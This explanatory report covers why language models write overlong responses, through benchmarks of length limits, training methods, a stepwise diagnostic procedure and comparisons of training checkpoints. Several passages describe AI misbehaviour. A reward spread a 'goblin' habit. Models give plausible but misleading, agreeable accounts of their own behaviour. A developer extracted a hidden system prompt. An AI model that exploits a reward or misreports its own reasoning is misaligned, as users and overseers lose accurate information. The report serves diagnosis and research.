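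A numerical limit is clearer but harder to follow, because the model has to judge how much it has written. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the word count at the end of each response. The models tended to underestimate their length when they overshot a short limit and overestimate it when they fell short of a long one. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the number requested in the prompt even when its response was a different length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes drafted a response in its reasoning, counted the words and revised the draft, which partly solved the problem for short limits but not for long ones.

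A model told to leave out introductions or repetition doesn't have to count, but it can still write a long answer. Few studies have measured how well models follow such requests. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, telling six models to use a given keyword exactly once. The models complied 77% of the time, compared with 47% when told to write an exact number of words. But including one keyword is much simpler than deciding which caveats matter.

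A word limit also doesn't make a model choose what matters most. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) had models critique photographs from an online forum. When they added a limit of 50 to 150 words to one prompt, the average critique from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, fell from 397 words to 135. With a range of 30 to 60 words and a slightly different prompt, the average was 48, close to the human average of 54. But even at human length, the models tried to cover nearly every aspect of a photograph, while people picked out a few.

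### Word limits in 2024

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), Yuan and colleagues tested whether the leading models of the time kept to a maximum length. They took 802 requests from AlpacaEval and had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large answer each one without a limit. The length of the shortest answer became the limit for that request. They then told each model under test to answer in that many words or fewer. The limits were tight but realistic, since a strong model had already met each one without being asked.

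| Model | Over the limit, not told about it | Over the limit, told about it | Mean words, not told | Mean words, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% | 277 | 187 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% | 282 | 180 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 219 | 183 |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 223 | 158 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.2% | 10.2% | 302 | 154 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.6% | 7.0% | 303 | 145 |

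The instruction shortened every model's responses. GPT-4 Turbo's became a third shorter on average, but almost half still exceeded their length limits. Without the instruction, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large exceeded the limits less often, partly because their own answers helped set them.

The two Llama models wrote the longest responses when they had no length limit and the shortest when they had one. A model that writes long responses by default can still write short ones when asked. General ability doesn't explain how well the models kept to the limits, since Llama 3 8B was the weakest of the six and broke the fewest.

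Some of the violations may be trivial. The counting program splits contractions such as "don't" into two words, so it could mark a response as too long when a person would count it as just within the limit.

### Training models to follow length requests

Yuan and colleagues noticed that public training data contained few length instructions, so they added some to ordinary comparisons between two responses. Suppose labellers preferred a 200-word response to a 120-word one. One new training example sets a limit of 210 words, which both responses meet, so the longer one is still preferred. Another sets a limit above 120 words but below 200, which only the shorter one meets, so the shorter one is preferred.

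They then used DPO to train models on these examples together with the original comparisons. A Llama 2 70B base model trained only on the original comparisons broke the limit in 65.8% of its responses. Adding the examples reduced the rate to 7.1%. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth, the rate stayed below 10%, while the model trained without the added examples broke nearly every limit. For a Llama 2 chat model, which broke fewer limits to begin with, the rate fell from 15.1% to 2.7%.

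The training had no consistent effect on length when the prompt set no limit. Two of the four models trained this way wrote somewhat more than their counterparts trained with ordinary DPO, and two wrote somewhat less. A developer who wants shorter responses by default therefore needs to change something else, such as the reward.

Length training may also work only for the units used in training. Schenke and Baumann (2025), in *Controlled Diversity*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that ended with a length requirement. They set each target to match the length of the example response, measured in characters, letters, seconds of speech or centimetres of print. The model's average deviation from the target fell from 108% to 7.61% after one round of 128,000 examples. Two more rounds and a form of preference training reduced it to 3.12%. But the skill did not carry over to word-count targets.

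*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* calls limits in characters or sentences unreliable for GPT-5. In the summarisation tests described earlier, however, a model asked for a set number of sentences almost always produced that number. Deployers should therefore test the unit of length they plan to use.

### Exact targets and short ranges

Recent models still often miss exact word counts. Zhan and colleagues asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words to 100 simple questions, with three attempts at each. Across eleven models, 50.5% of the answers missed the target, though usually narrowly, with an average error of 0.71 words. When the researchers accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, the six models tested this way missed 10.6% of the time.

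| Model | Missed the exact count | Missed the 8–12 range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.3% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.3% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 63.7% | 8.0% |
| Mistral Small | 75.3% | 23.3% |

GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, so it could not draft an answer and count the words first. The averages leave out two Gemini models, whose saved answers were so short that the software may have failed to record them properly.

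Most deployers don't need an exact count, so the range is the more useful result. Roughly 7% of the answers were longer than 12 words and 3% were shorter than 8. Still, simple questions with one-sentence answers are an easy test of an upper limit.

### Upper limits on longer responses

Models break upper limits far more often when they have a lot to cover. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) gave models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra long packets of military planning documents and asked for a brief of no more than 3,000 words. Software enforced the limit before grading. Only 285 of at least 540 briefs stayed below the limit, so nearly half, and perhaps more, reached it. This figure combines all the models, so it doesn't show which ones were responsible.

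LIFEBench's results seem more favourable. It tested 26 models from early 2025 or before on ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, and scored them from 0 to 100. When the target is exact, a response scores 82 if it is 10% too long and 61 if it is 10% too short. Nineteen models averaged above 90 when given an upper limit, but 23 averaged below 60 when given an exact target. GPT-4o scored 97.0 on upper limits and 49.1 on exact targets.

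The high scores on upper limits are partly due to the choice of limits. A 600-word answer meets any limit of 1,024 words or more, whether or not the limit affected its length. Yuan and colleagues set every limit at the length of a short answer to the same request, which is why GPT-4o could do so much worse in their test. Their method better shows whether a limit will shorten an overlong response.

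Long documents in the prompt can also make length requests less effective. In another LIFEBench test, 21 of the 26 models followed the requested length less closely when they had to continue a longer text. Deployers who put long documents in their prompts should therefore test word limits with those documents included.

### Long targets

When a prompt asks for thousands of words, models tend to write too little. No model on LIFEBench consistently scored above 40 on exact targets of 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, more than 10% of responses on average stopped early, refused the task or otherwise avoided it. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found that most models writing stories were reasonably accurate for targets below about 10,000 tokens but fell short of longer ones.

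Both tests used mostly older models, so current ones may write more before falling short. But the results show that poor length control can also make responses too short. The same model could write 300 words when 30 would do, and stop at 3,000 when a user wants 8,000.

### How the wording affects compliance

Rewording a length instruction can make models less likely to follow it, even when the meaning stays the same. In Zhan and colleagues' test, models followed "Answer using exactly eight words" and its equivalents for other lengths 49.5% of the time, but followed "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" only 28.9% of the time. Five human readers almost always understood both wordings as requiring the exact number.

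Negative wording is only part of the explanation. Models complied with "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" 50.1% of the time, as often as with the simple version. In a separate test of nine models, moving the requested number to the end of a positive sentence cut compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%.

The models also differed in which wordings lowered their compliance. Putting the number last cut Claude Opus 4.8's compliance from 80.7% to 35.7%, but the "avoid" version didn't reduce it. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied much less with the "avoid" version than with the number-last version. A short, positive sentence with the number near the start is a sensible default, but a few versions are worth testing on the model in use. Wording probably matters less for an upper limit or a range, since "avoid" lowered compliance with the 8–12 range by only about 9 percentage points.

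### What developers say about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their guides how their recent models respond to requests for brevity, but they give no length measurements to support these descriptions.

Anthropic says a short conciseness instruction is effective on Claude Opus 5, despite the model's long default responses. It suggests asking for focused, brief responses that keep caveats short and devote most of the text to the main answer. If the system prompt is long, Anthropic recommends repeating the request briefly near the end. Files the model writes, such as reports, are often longer too, and Anthropic recommends a separate instruction for those.

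OpenAI warns that an old instruction such as "Keep it short" can make some GPT-5.6 responses too brief, because the model is more concise by default than GPT-5.5. It advises developers to check whether they still need such instructions, and to state what a short answer must keep. Its sample prompt instructs the model to keep required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps, and to cut introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background first.

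GPT-6 Astra usually gives detailed, formatted responses. For applications that need plainer text, OpenAI suggests asking for clear, concise paragraphs, with lists only where they suit the information. Part of that request is about layout, so it may make a response look less cluttered without making it much shorter.

These descriptions are plausible, since each developer can observe its own model on a large scale and has little reason to invent a fault. They don't show how large the differences are.

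### What brevity costs

The clearest example of harm from a brevity instruction is one that Anthropic had to withdraw from Claude Code. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it added word limits to the product's system prompt on 16 April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, to offset that model's wordiness. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail.

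Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines from the system prompt to measure their effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Removing one line at a time isolates its effect well, and the drop appeared on two models. But Anthropic reports a loss on only one evaluation, which it doesn't name, and gives no margin of error. It also says the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes. The test doesn't show which of the two limits caused the drop. The limit on text between tool calls may have been more harmful, because a coding agent can use that text as notes for later steps. If so, a 100-word limit on an ordinary chat reply could be harmless.

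Brevity can also make answers less complete, as the BenchOverflow reminder did for most models. The loss is likely to be greater when a task has many required parts. MA-Bench checks each brief against a list of about 126 requirements on average and gives no credit for style. Scores correlated more strongly with length without the word limit (a rank correlation of 0.70) than with it (0.26). Better models may also write more, so this doesn't prove that the extra length raised the scores. But about 60% of the positive requirements that models failed under the limit were missing from their answers entirely.

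A request to keep caveats short can remove a stock reminder to consult a professional, which few users will miss, but it could also remove a warning that two medicines interact. The BenchOverflow figures don't distinguish missing warnings from other missing details. A deployer whose users rely on such warnings should list the ones that responses must keep, then check that the shortened responses include them.

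## How can test prompts separate a prompting failure from a training failure?

A deployer can usually find the source of over-long responses by sending the same requests under different conditions and comparing the lengths. As *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) explains, prompt engineering changes the input to a model, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. If length changes when only the prompt does, the prompt caused the difference. Any excess length that remains with a clear prompt and correct settings probably comes from training. To find out which stage of training caused it, a developer has to compare versions of the model.

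### The three kinds of failure

Each kind of failure has its own test:

- A settings failure comes from the sampling settings, stop conditions or message formatting. It disappears when the deployer corrects these and leaves the prompt and the model alone.
- A prompting failure comes from the system prompt, its examples or the earlier conversation. It disappears when the deployer corrects the prompt, with the same settings and the same model.
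- A training failure persists under correct settings and a clear prompt.

One response can suffer from all three, so asking how many words each adds is more useful than picking a single label.

Training failures take two forms. A model with an unsuitable default length writes too much when the prompt doesn't mention length, but writes less when told to. A model with weak control over length writes too much even when clearly told to be brief.

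A deployer and a developer may classify an unsuitable default differently, because they can disagree about whether a prompt that doesn't mention length is clear. The deployer can't retrain the model but can add "Answer in one or two sentences", so the missing instruction looks like a fault in the prompt. The developer can change the training and is responsible for all users, including those who never write a system prompt, so the same excess looks like a training failure. Both would call weak control a training failure, since better instructions don't fix it.

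The system prompt clearly had weak control over the base model that Raghavendra and colleagues tested, although its answers were too short rather than too long. The prompt often failed to make the model write out its steps, but fine-tuning succeeded. Most current assistants usually write much less when asked. *YIELD* (2026), which trains models to interview people for information, argues that controlling length through longer prompts is inherently unreliable because it works against the model's default. That claim is too pessimistic for most current assistants, but it is a good reason to test a length instruction before relying on it.

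### Choosing the requests

About twenty real requests make a reasonable test set. For each one, the deployer writes the shortest sufficient answer and lists the facts it must contain. Without these, the deployer can't tell surplus words from useful ones.

The test prompts should include several kinds of request, because results can differ between them. Borisov and colleagues consider it essential to separate results by category to find out which interactions cause the excess. Their benchmark uses unclear inputs to measure a model's tendency to give a full answer when it has little to go on, and requests for one line of code to expose unnecessary formatting and explanation. A model that is wordy only about code needs a narrower fix than one that is wordy about everything. The set should also include a few requests that need long answers, to check whether a fix makes those answers too short.

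### The procedure

The order matters because a fault in an early step would distort all the later comparisons.

1. Fix the settings and check the stop reasons. Use the same model version, verbosity setting and reasoning effort throughout, with a token limit high enough for ordinary responses to end by themselves. If responses run into the limit or continue with an invented user message, repair that fault first.
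2. Send each request several times with the deployed prompt, and count the words in the visible responses. The average is the baseline, and the spread shows how much length varies by chance.
3. Send the same requests without the system prompt, examples or earlier messages. Keep any facts that the answer depends on. If the system prompt contains a shop's returns policy, the bare request needs the policy too, or the model has to answer a vaguer question.
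4. Go back to the deployed prompt and remove one part at a time, restoring each part before removing the next. OpenAI recommends this method for GPT-5.6. Files of instructions that an agent loads also count as parts, since OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to them than earlier models.
5. Replace long examples with short ones that answer the same questions in the same format. Removing the examples takes away their content and layout as well as their length, while this swap changes mainly the length.
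6. Add a clear limit, such as "Answer in at most 60 words", to the bare request and then to the deployed prompt.
7. Repeat the test later in a conversation, for example after ten exchanges. A forum post titled *FYI* quotes OpenAI's GPT-5 guide, which warns that a model may follow Markdown instructions in the system prompt less closely as a conversation grows. The guide recommends repeating them every three to five user messages. Length instructions could fade in the same way.
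8. Check the shortened responses against the list of required facts.

The results have these implications:

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Responses reach a high token limit, or run on after a complete answer | A settings failure, or a model that did not learn to stop |
| The bare request gets a short response and the deployed prompt a long one | A prompting failure |
| Removing one part of the prompt shortens the response | That part adds length, at least in combination with the others |
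| No single removal helps, but the bare request gets a much shorter response | Two or more parts have the same effect, so the deployer should remove them together |
| Short examples give shorter responses | The length of the old examples was responsible, and the deployer can keep examples in the prompt |
| The bare request gets a long response, but a limit shortens it to about the right length | An unsuitable default length |
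| The bare request gets a long response even with several wordings of the limit | Weak control |
| The limit works on the bare request but not in the deployed prompt | Something else in the prompt conflicts with the limit |
| The limit works at first but not later in the conversation | The instruction has faded, or the model is matching its earlier replies |
| The short responses omit required facts | The limit is too tight, or the prompt needs to say what must stay |

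### A worked case

Suppose a shop's support assistant answers simple questions about returns at great length. Its system prompt contains general instructions and three long example replies. An answer of 60 words would be enough. The first tests, with invented results, give these averages:

| Condition | Average length in words |
|---|---|
| Deployed prompt | 420 |
| Deployed prompt without its examples | 210 |
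| Bare request | 180 |
| *Sufficient answer* | *60* |

The deployed assistant writes 360 words too many. Removing the examples from the prompt cuts 210 words, or 58% of the excess, and leaves a 210-word response. Removing the rest of the prompt cuts another 30 words. The remaining 120 excess words come from the model's default length, which is 180 words when 60 would be enough.

The deployer should change the examples first. If they also show the model a format the shop needs, replacing them with short ones is better than deleting them. Short examples might even bring the average below 210 words, because they would also counteract the model's tendency to write long responses by default.

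Next, the deployer adds a limit of 60 words to the bare request. If the average falls to 65 words, the limit has removed 115 of the 120 surplus words, so prompting can correct the default. The deployer can add the limit to the system prompt and treat the whole problem as a prompting failure. The model's developer would still count the 120 surplus words as a training failure.

If the average only falls to 170 words, control is weak. Correcting the prompt would still be worthwhile, since it would shorten responses from 420 words to about 170. To get much closer to 60, the deployer would have to try a verbosity setting, fine-tune the model or choose a different one. An average of 110 would lie between the two cases, and whether that is good enough depends on the product.

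### When parts of the prompt interact

The calculation above assumes that the examples and the other instructions add their words independently. Sending the request with the examples but without the other instructions tests this assumption. If $L$ is the average length in each condition, the interaction between the two parts is

$$L(\text{both})-L(\text{examples only})-L(\text{instructions only})+L(\text{bare}).$$

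If the examples alone gave 390 words, the interaction would be $420-390-210+180=0$. The examples would then add 210 words whether or not the other instructions were present.

If the examples alone gave only 200 words, the interaction would be 190 words. The examples by themselves would add 20 words to the bare request and the instructions by themselves would add 30, so most of the excess would appear only when the prompt contained both. A sentence such as "match the level of detail in the examples" could have this effect. Removing either the examples or that sentence would then solve most of the problem, so it would be misleading to attribute all 210 words to the examples.

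Parts of a prompt can also hide each other's effects. If one paragraph contains "be thorough" and another contains "cover every aspect", deleting either may change nothing because the other still applies. A deployer who only removed one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither lengthens responses. Adding each part by itself to the bare request can reveal such pairs. For a prompt with five parts, removing each part and adding each part separately takes 12 versions, including the full prompt and the bare request, while testing every combination would take 32.

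Removing some parts of the prompt may make responses longer. Those parts helped limit length, so a deployer who is simplifying the prompt should keep them.

### How many responses are enough?

The number of responses needed depends on the size of the difference. If lengths in each condition have a standard deviation of $s$ words, and each condition has $n$ independent responses, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

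$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

A common rule is to take a difference seriously when it is at least twice its standard error. If the standard deviation is 60 words, five responses per condition give a standard error of 38 words. That is precise enough to detect the 210 words from the examples in the worked case, but the 30 words from the rest of the prompt could easily be chance.

The deployer would need 32 responses per condition to reduce the standard error to 15 words. Even then, a true difference of 30 words would pass the test only about half the time, because the measured difference would fall below 30 as often as above it. About 63 responses per condition would raise the chance to roughly 80%. Detecting a 30-word difference is rarely worth that much effort when the examples add 210 words.

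Testing many requests is more informative than repeating one request many times, since a single request might be unusual. The deployer can calculate the difference between prompt versions for each request, then average across requests. Testing 12 versions of the prompt on 20 requests, with five responses each, takes 1,200 responses. The deployer can reduce that number by starting with the full prompt, the bare request and the version without examples, then testing smaller parts only if the gap between the full prompt and the bare request is large.

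At a temperature of zero, repeated responses to the same request are often nearly identical, so they add little information. The deployer then needs more requests, or several phrasings of each. Published evaluations can use few repeats because each run covers many different prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, averages the scores in one of its main comparisons over three runs of whole benchmarks.

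A few runaway responses can also inflate the average. If 19 responses are 60 words long and one is 2,000, the average is 157. Reporting the median and the longest response as well makes this easy to spot.

### What a length instruction can prove

A model that follows a length limit is able to be brief, but its default responses could still be long because of its fine-tuning examples or its reward. A successful instruction therefore doesn't show that the old prompt caused the problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress GPT-5.5's frequent references to goblins. The instruction helped control the habit even though it had come from training.

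If a model ignores a length limit, the instruction may be at fault. Compliance can depend heavily on wording, so a deployer should try several versions before concluding that the model controls length poorly. The limit must also be achievable. A model can't cover five required sections properly in 60 words, and a limit that short conflicts with an instruction to "explain every step". Testing the limit first on the request alone, without other instructions, avoids most such conflicts.

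Even a bare request may reach the model with hidden instructions. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API. The model returned the correct date, which it could not have learned in training. Another developer, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appears to be the hidden text. The text sets a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 and instructs the model to defer to any length the user or developer requests.

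Willison could not confirm the text but suspected it was accurate. A later post in the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* quotes a longer version for GPT-5.2, also unconfirmed. That version has the same score of 3 and includes an instruction to be "concise and information-dense".

If these texts are genuine, the default length that a deployer measures on such a model reflects both training and a hidden prompt. This weakens any conclusion about training, but it matters little to the deployer in practice, who can't remove the hidden prompt but can override its default. The same model may have different hidden prompts in a chat app and in the programming interface, so the test should use whichever one the product uses. With an open-weight model, the deployer can print the exact text the software sends and look for instructions the template inserted.

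### Why not ask the model?

When a user asks a model why its response was so long, the model usually gives a plausible reason, which is weak evidence of the actual cause. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates such an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it produced the original answer. The explanation may also be coherent but misleading because the model tends to agree with the user. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites evidence that models' explanations sometimes systematically omit the factors that determined their decisions.

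The wording of a question can influence how a model explains its behavior. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models can contradict themselves when asked a similar question in different words, and may be biased towards confirming a hypothesis whether or not it is true. A deployer who asks "Did the long examples make you write so much?" might therefore get a yes even if the examples had no effect.

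The same review reports that training models to introspect can make their accounts more faithful, so this weakness may not be permanent. Models also seem better able to describe their prompt than their training, since the prompt is part of the text they are working from. When Willison asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting, it answered "about 3/10", which matches the extracted text.

OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6 Astra to name the file and quote the instruction whenever one of its instruction files causes it to pause or depart from what the user wanted. A deployer could similarly ask a model to quote any instruction in the prompt that led it to write a long response, then remove that instruction first to see whether responses get shorter.

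### Two published diagnoses

No company seems to have published a diagnosis of over-long responses that follows all of these steps. But Anthropic and OpenAI have traced other faults by similar methods, and both ran into problems that could affect a test of response length.

In April 2026 Anthropic identified three reasons why some users had found Claude Code's responses worse. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort in March, and later that month it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. In April it added the word limits to the system prompt. Because these changes reached different users at different times, together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline.

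Faults in the settings, the software and the prompt had produced what could have been mistaken for a fault in the model. People who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, as one would expect if the problem lay in the product. The software bug took over a week to find, partly because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. For the same reason, deployers should run length tests through the real product as well as a simplified script.

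When OpenAI investigated why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often, it had to separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of training. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that the references were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so there were about 78 times as many mentions per response with Nerdy as without it.

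Those figures alone don't rule out a prompting failure, because users who chose Nerdy may also have asked for more playful writing. OpenAI then examined a reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem.

OpenAI also tracked the mentions during training. They rose by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt. The habit had apparently spread to responses without it. This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, because OpenAI doesn't report training a second model that differed only in this reward.

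A preference for long responses could spread in the same way. If a developer rewarded detail only in answers to research questions, the model might also start to give longer answers to questions about shop opening times. A deployer who sent such a question with no other instructions would then get a long answer, with no sign that the developer had meant to reward detail only in research answers.

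### Comparing training checkpoints

Prompts can't reliably separate the effects of fine-tuning data from those of the reward, because both change the same model. Suppose one model writes 180 words by default because its example responses were long, and another does so because its reward favored length. Both could write 65 words when the prompt sets a limit. Only the developers could tell the causes apart, and they would have to change the example responses in one case and the reward in the other.

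Developers can save copies of the model after each stage of training, called checkpoints. Sending the same requests to each checkpoint, with the same settings and no system prompt, shows when the responses became long:

| Pattern | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Long after supervised fine-tuning, with little change later | The example responses |
| Short after fine-tuning, long after preference training | The comparisons or the reward model |
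| Short after preference training, long after further reinforcement learning | The reward used in that last stage |
| Short at every checkpoint, long in the product | The product's prompt or settings |

The comparison usually has to start after fine-tuning, because a base model may treat a bare request as the start of a document and continue it instead of answering. But Raghavendra and colleagues could include the base model in their small mathematics test, and most of the growth there came from fine-tuning.

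*Olmo 3* describes a case in which preference training made responses longer. After its own fine-tuning, the chat model gave succinct answers with no trace of reasoning, even though its developers had built it on a checkpoint already fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. Its responses became significantly longer only when preference training used comparisons in which the preferred response was much longer.

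The imbalance came partly from how the developers made the comparisons. In many pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one, and larger models tended to write more. In other pairs, an AI judge that favoured longer responses chose the winner. The developers responded by keeping only chat comparisons whose two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

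They tried several such cutoffs and picked the best checkpoint for each. They based the final choice on test scores, length and an informal reading of the responses. In a later stage, when checkpoints had equal average scores, they gave more weight to tests on which longer responses don't help. Otherwise, the choice of checkpoint could itself have favoured a wordy model.

The same training stage can shorten or lengthen responses, depending on the model it starts from. *DeReason* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model and to its base model. The fine-tuned model had inherited a wordy style, and its high-scoring responses shrank from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000, which was still long. The base model began at about 1,200 tokens, and its high-scoring responses kept their length or grew, while its low-scoring ones fell below 500.

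Finding the stage also doesn't show whether the added text was useful. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the average response to professional questions grew during reinforcement learning from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900. This happened with every model used to score the responses. The researchers say the growth could reflect useful elaboration, an incentive to be wordy or exploitation of the reward. The software cut off responses at 5,000 tokens, which affected 35% to 96% of them by the end, so they may have been much longer without the limit.

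The rewards used to train one model can also affect a later model's training data. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and explains that a habit can spread when developers reuse one model's rewarded outputs as training examples. If the same happened with length, the new model would already be wordy after fine-tuning. Comparing its checkpoints would suggest that the fine-tuning examples were the cause, although the habit began with the reward for an earlier model.

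A developer can directly test how example responses and the reward affect response length by training four versions of a model. Two would learn from the original example responses and two from shortened ones that keep the necessary content. Within each pair, one version would receive the ordinary reward and the other a reward corrected for length. From the average response length of each version, the developer could calculate how much each cause contributes and whether they interact, using the same formula as for the parts of a prompt. The developer would still have to check which versions gave complete answers, since shorter responses are an improvement only if they keep what users need.
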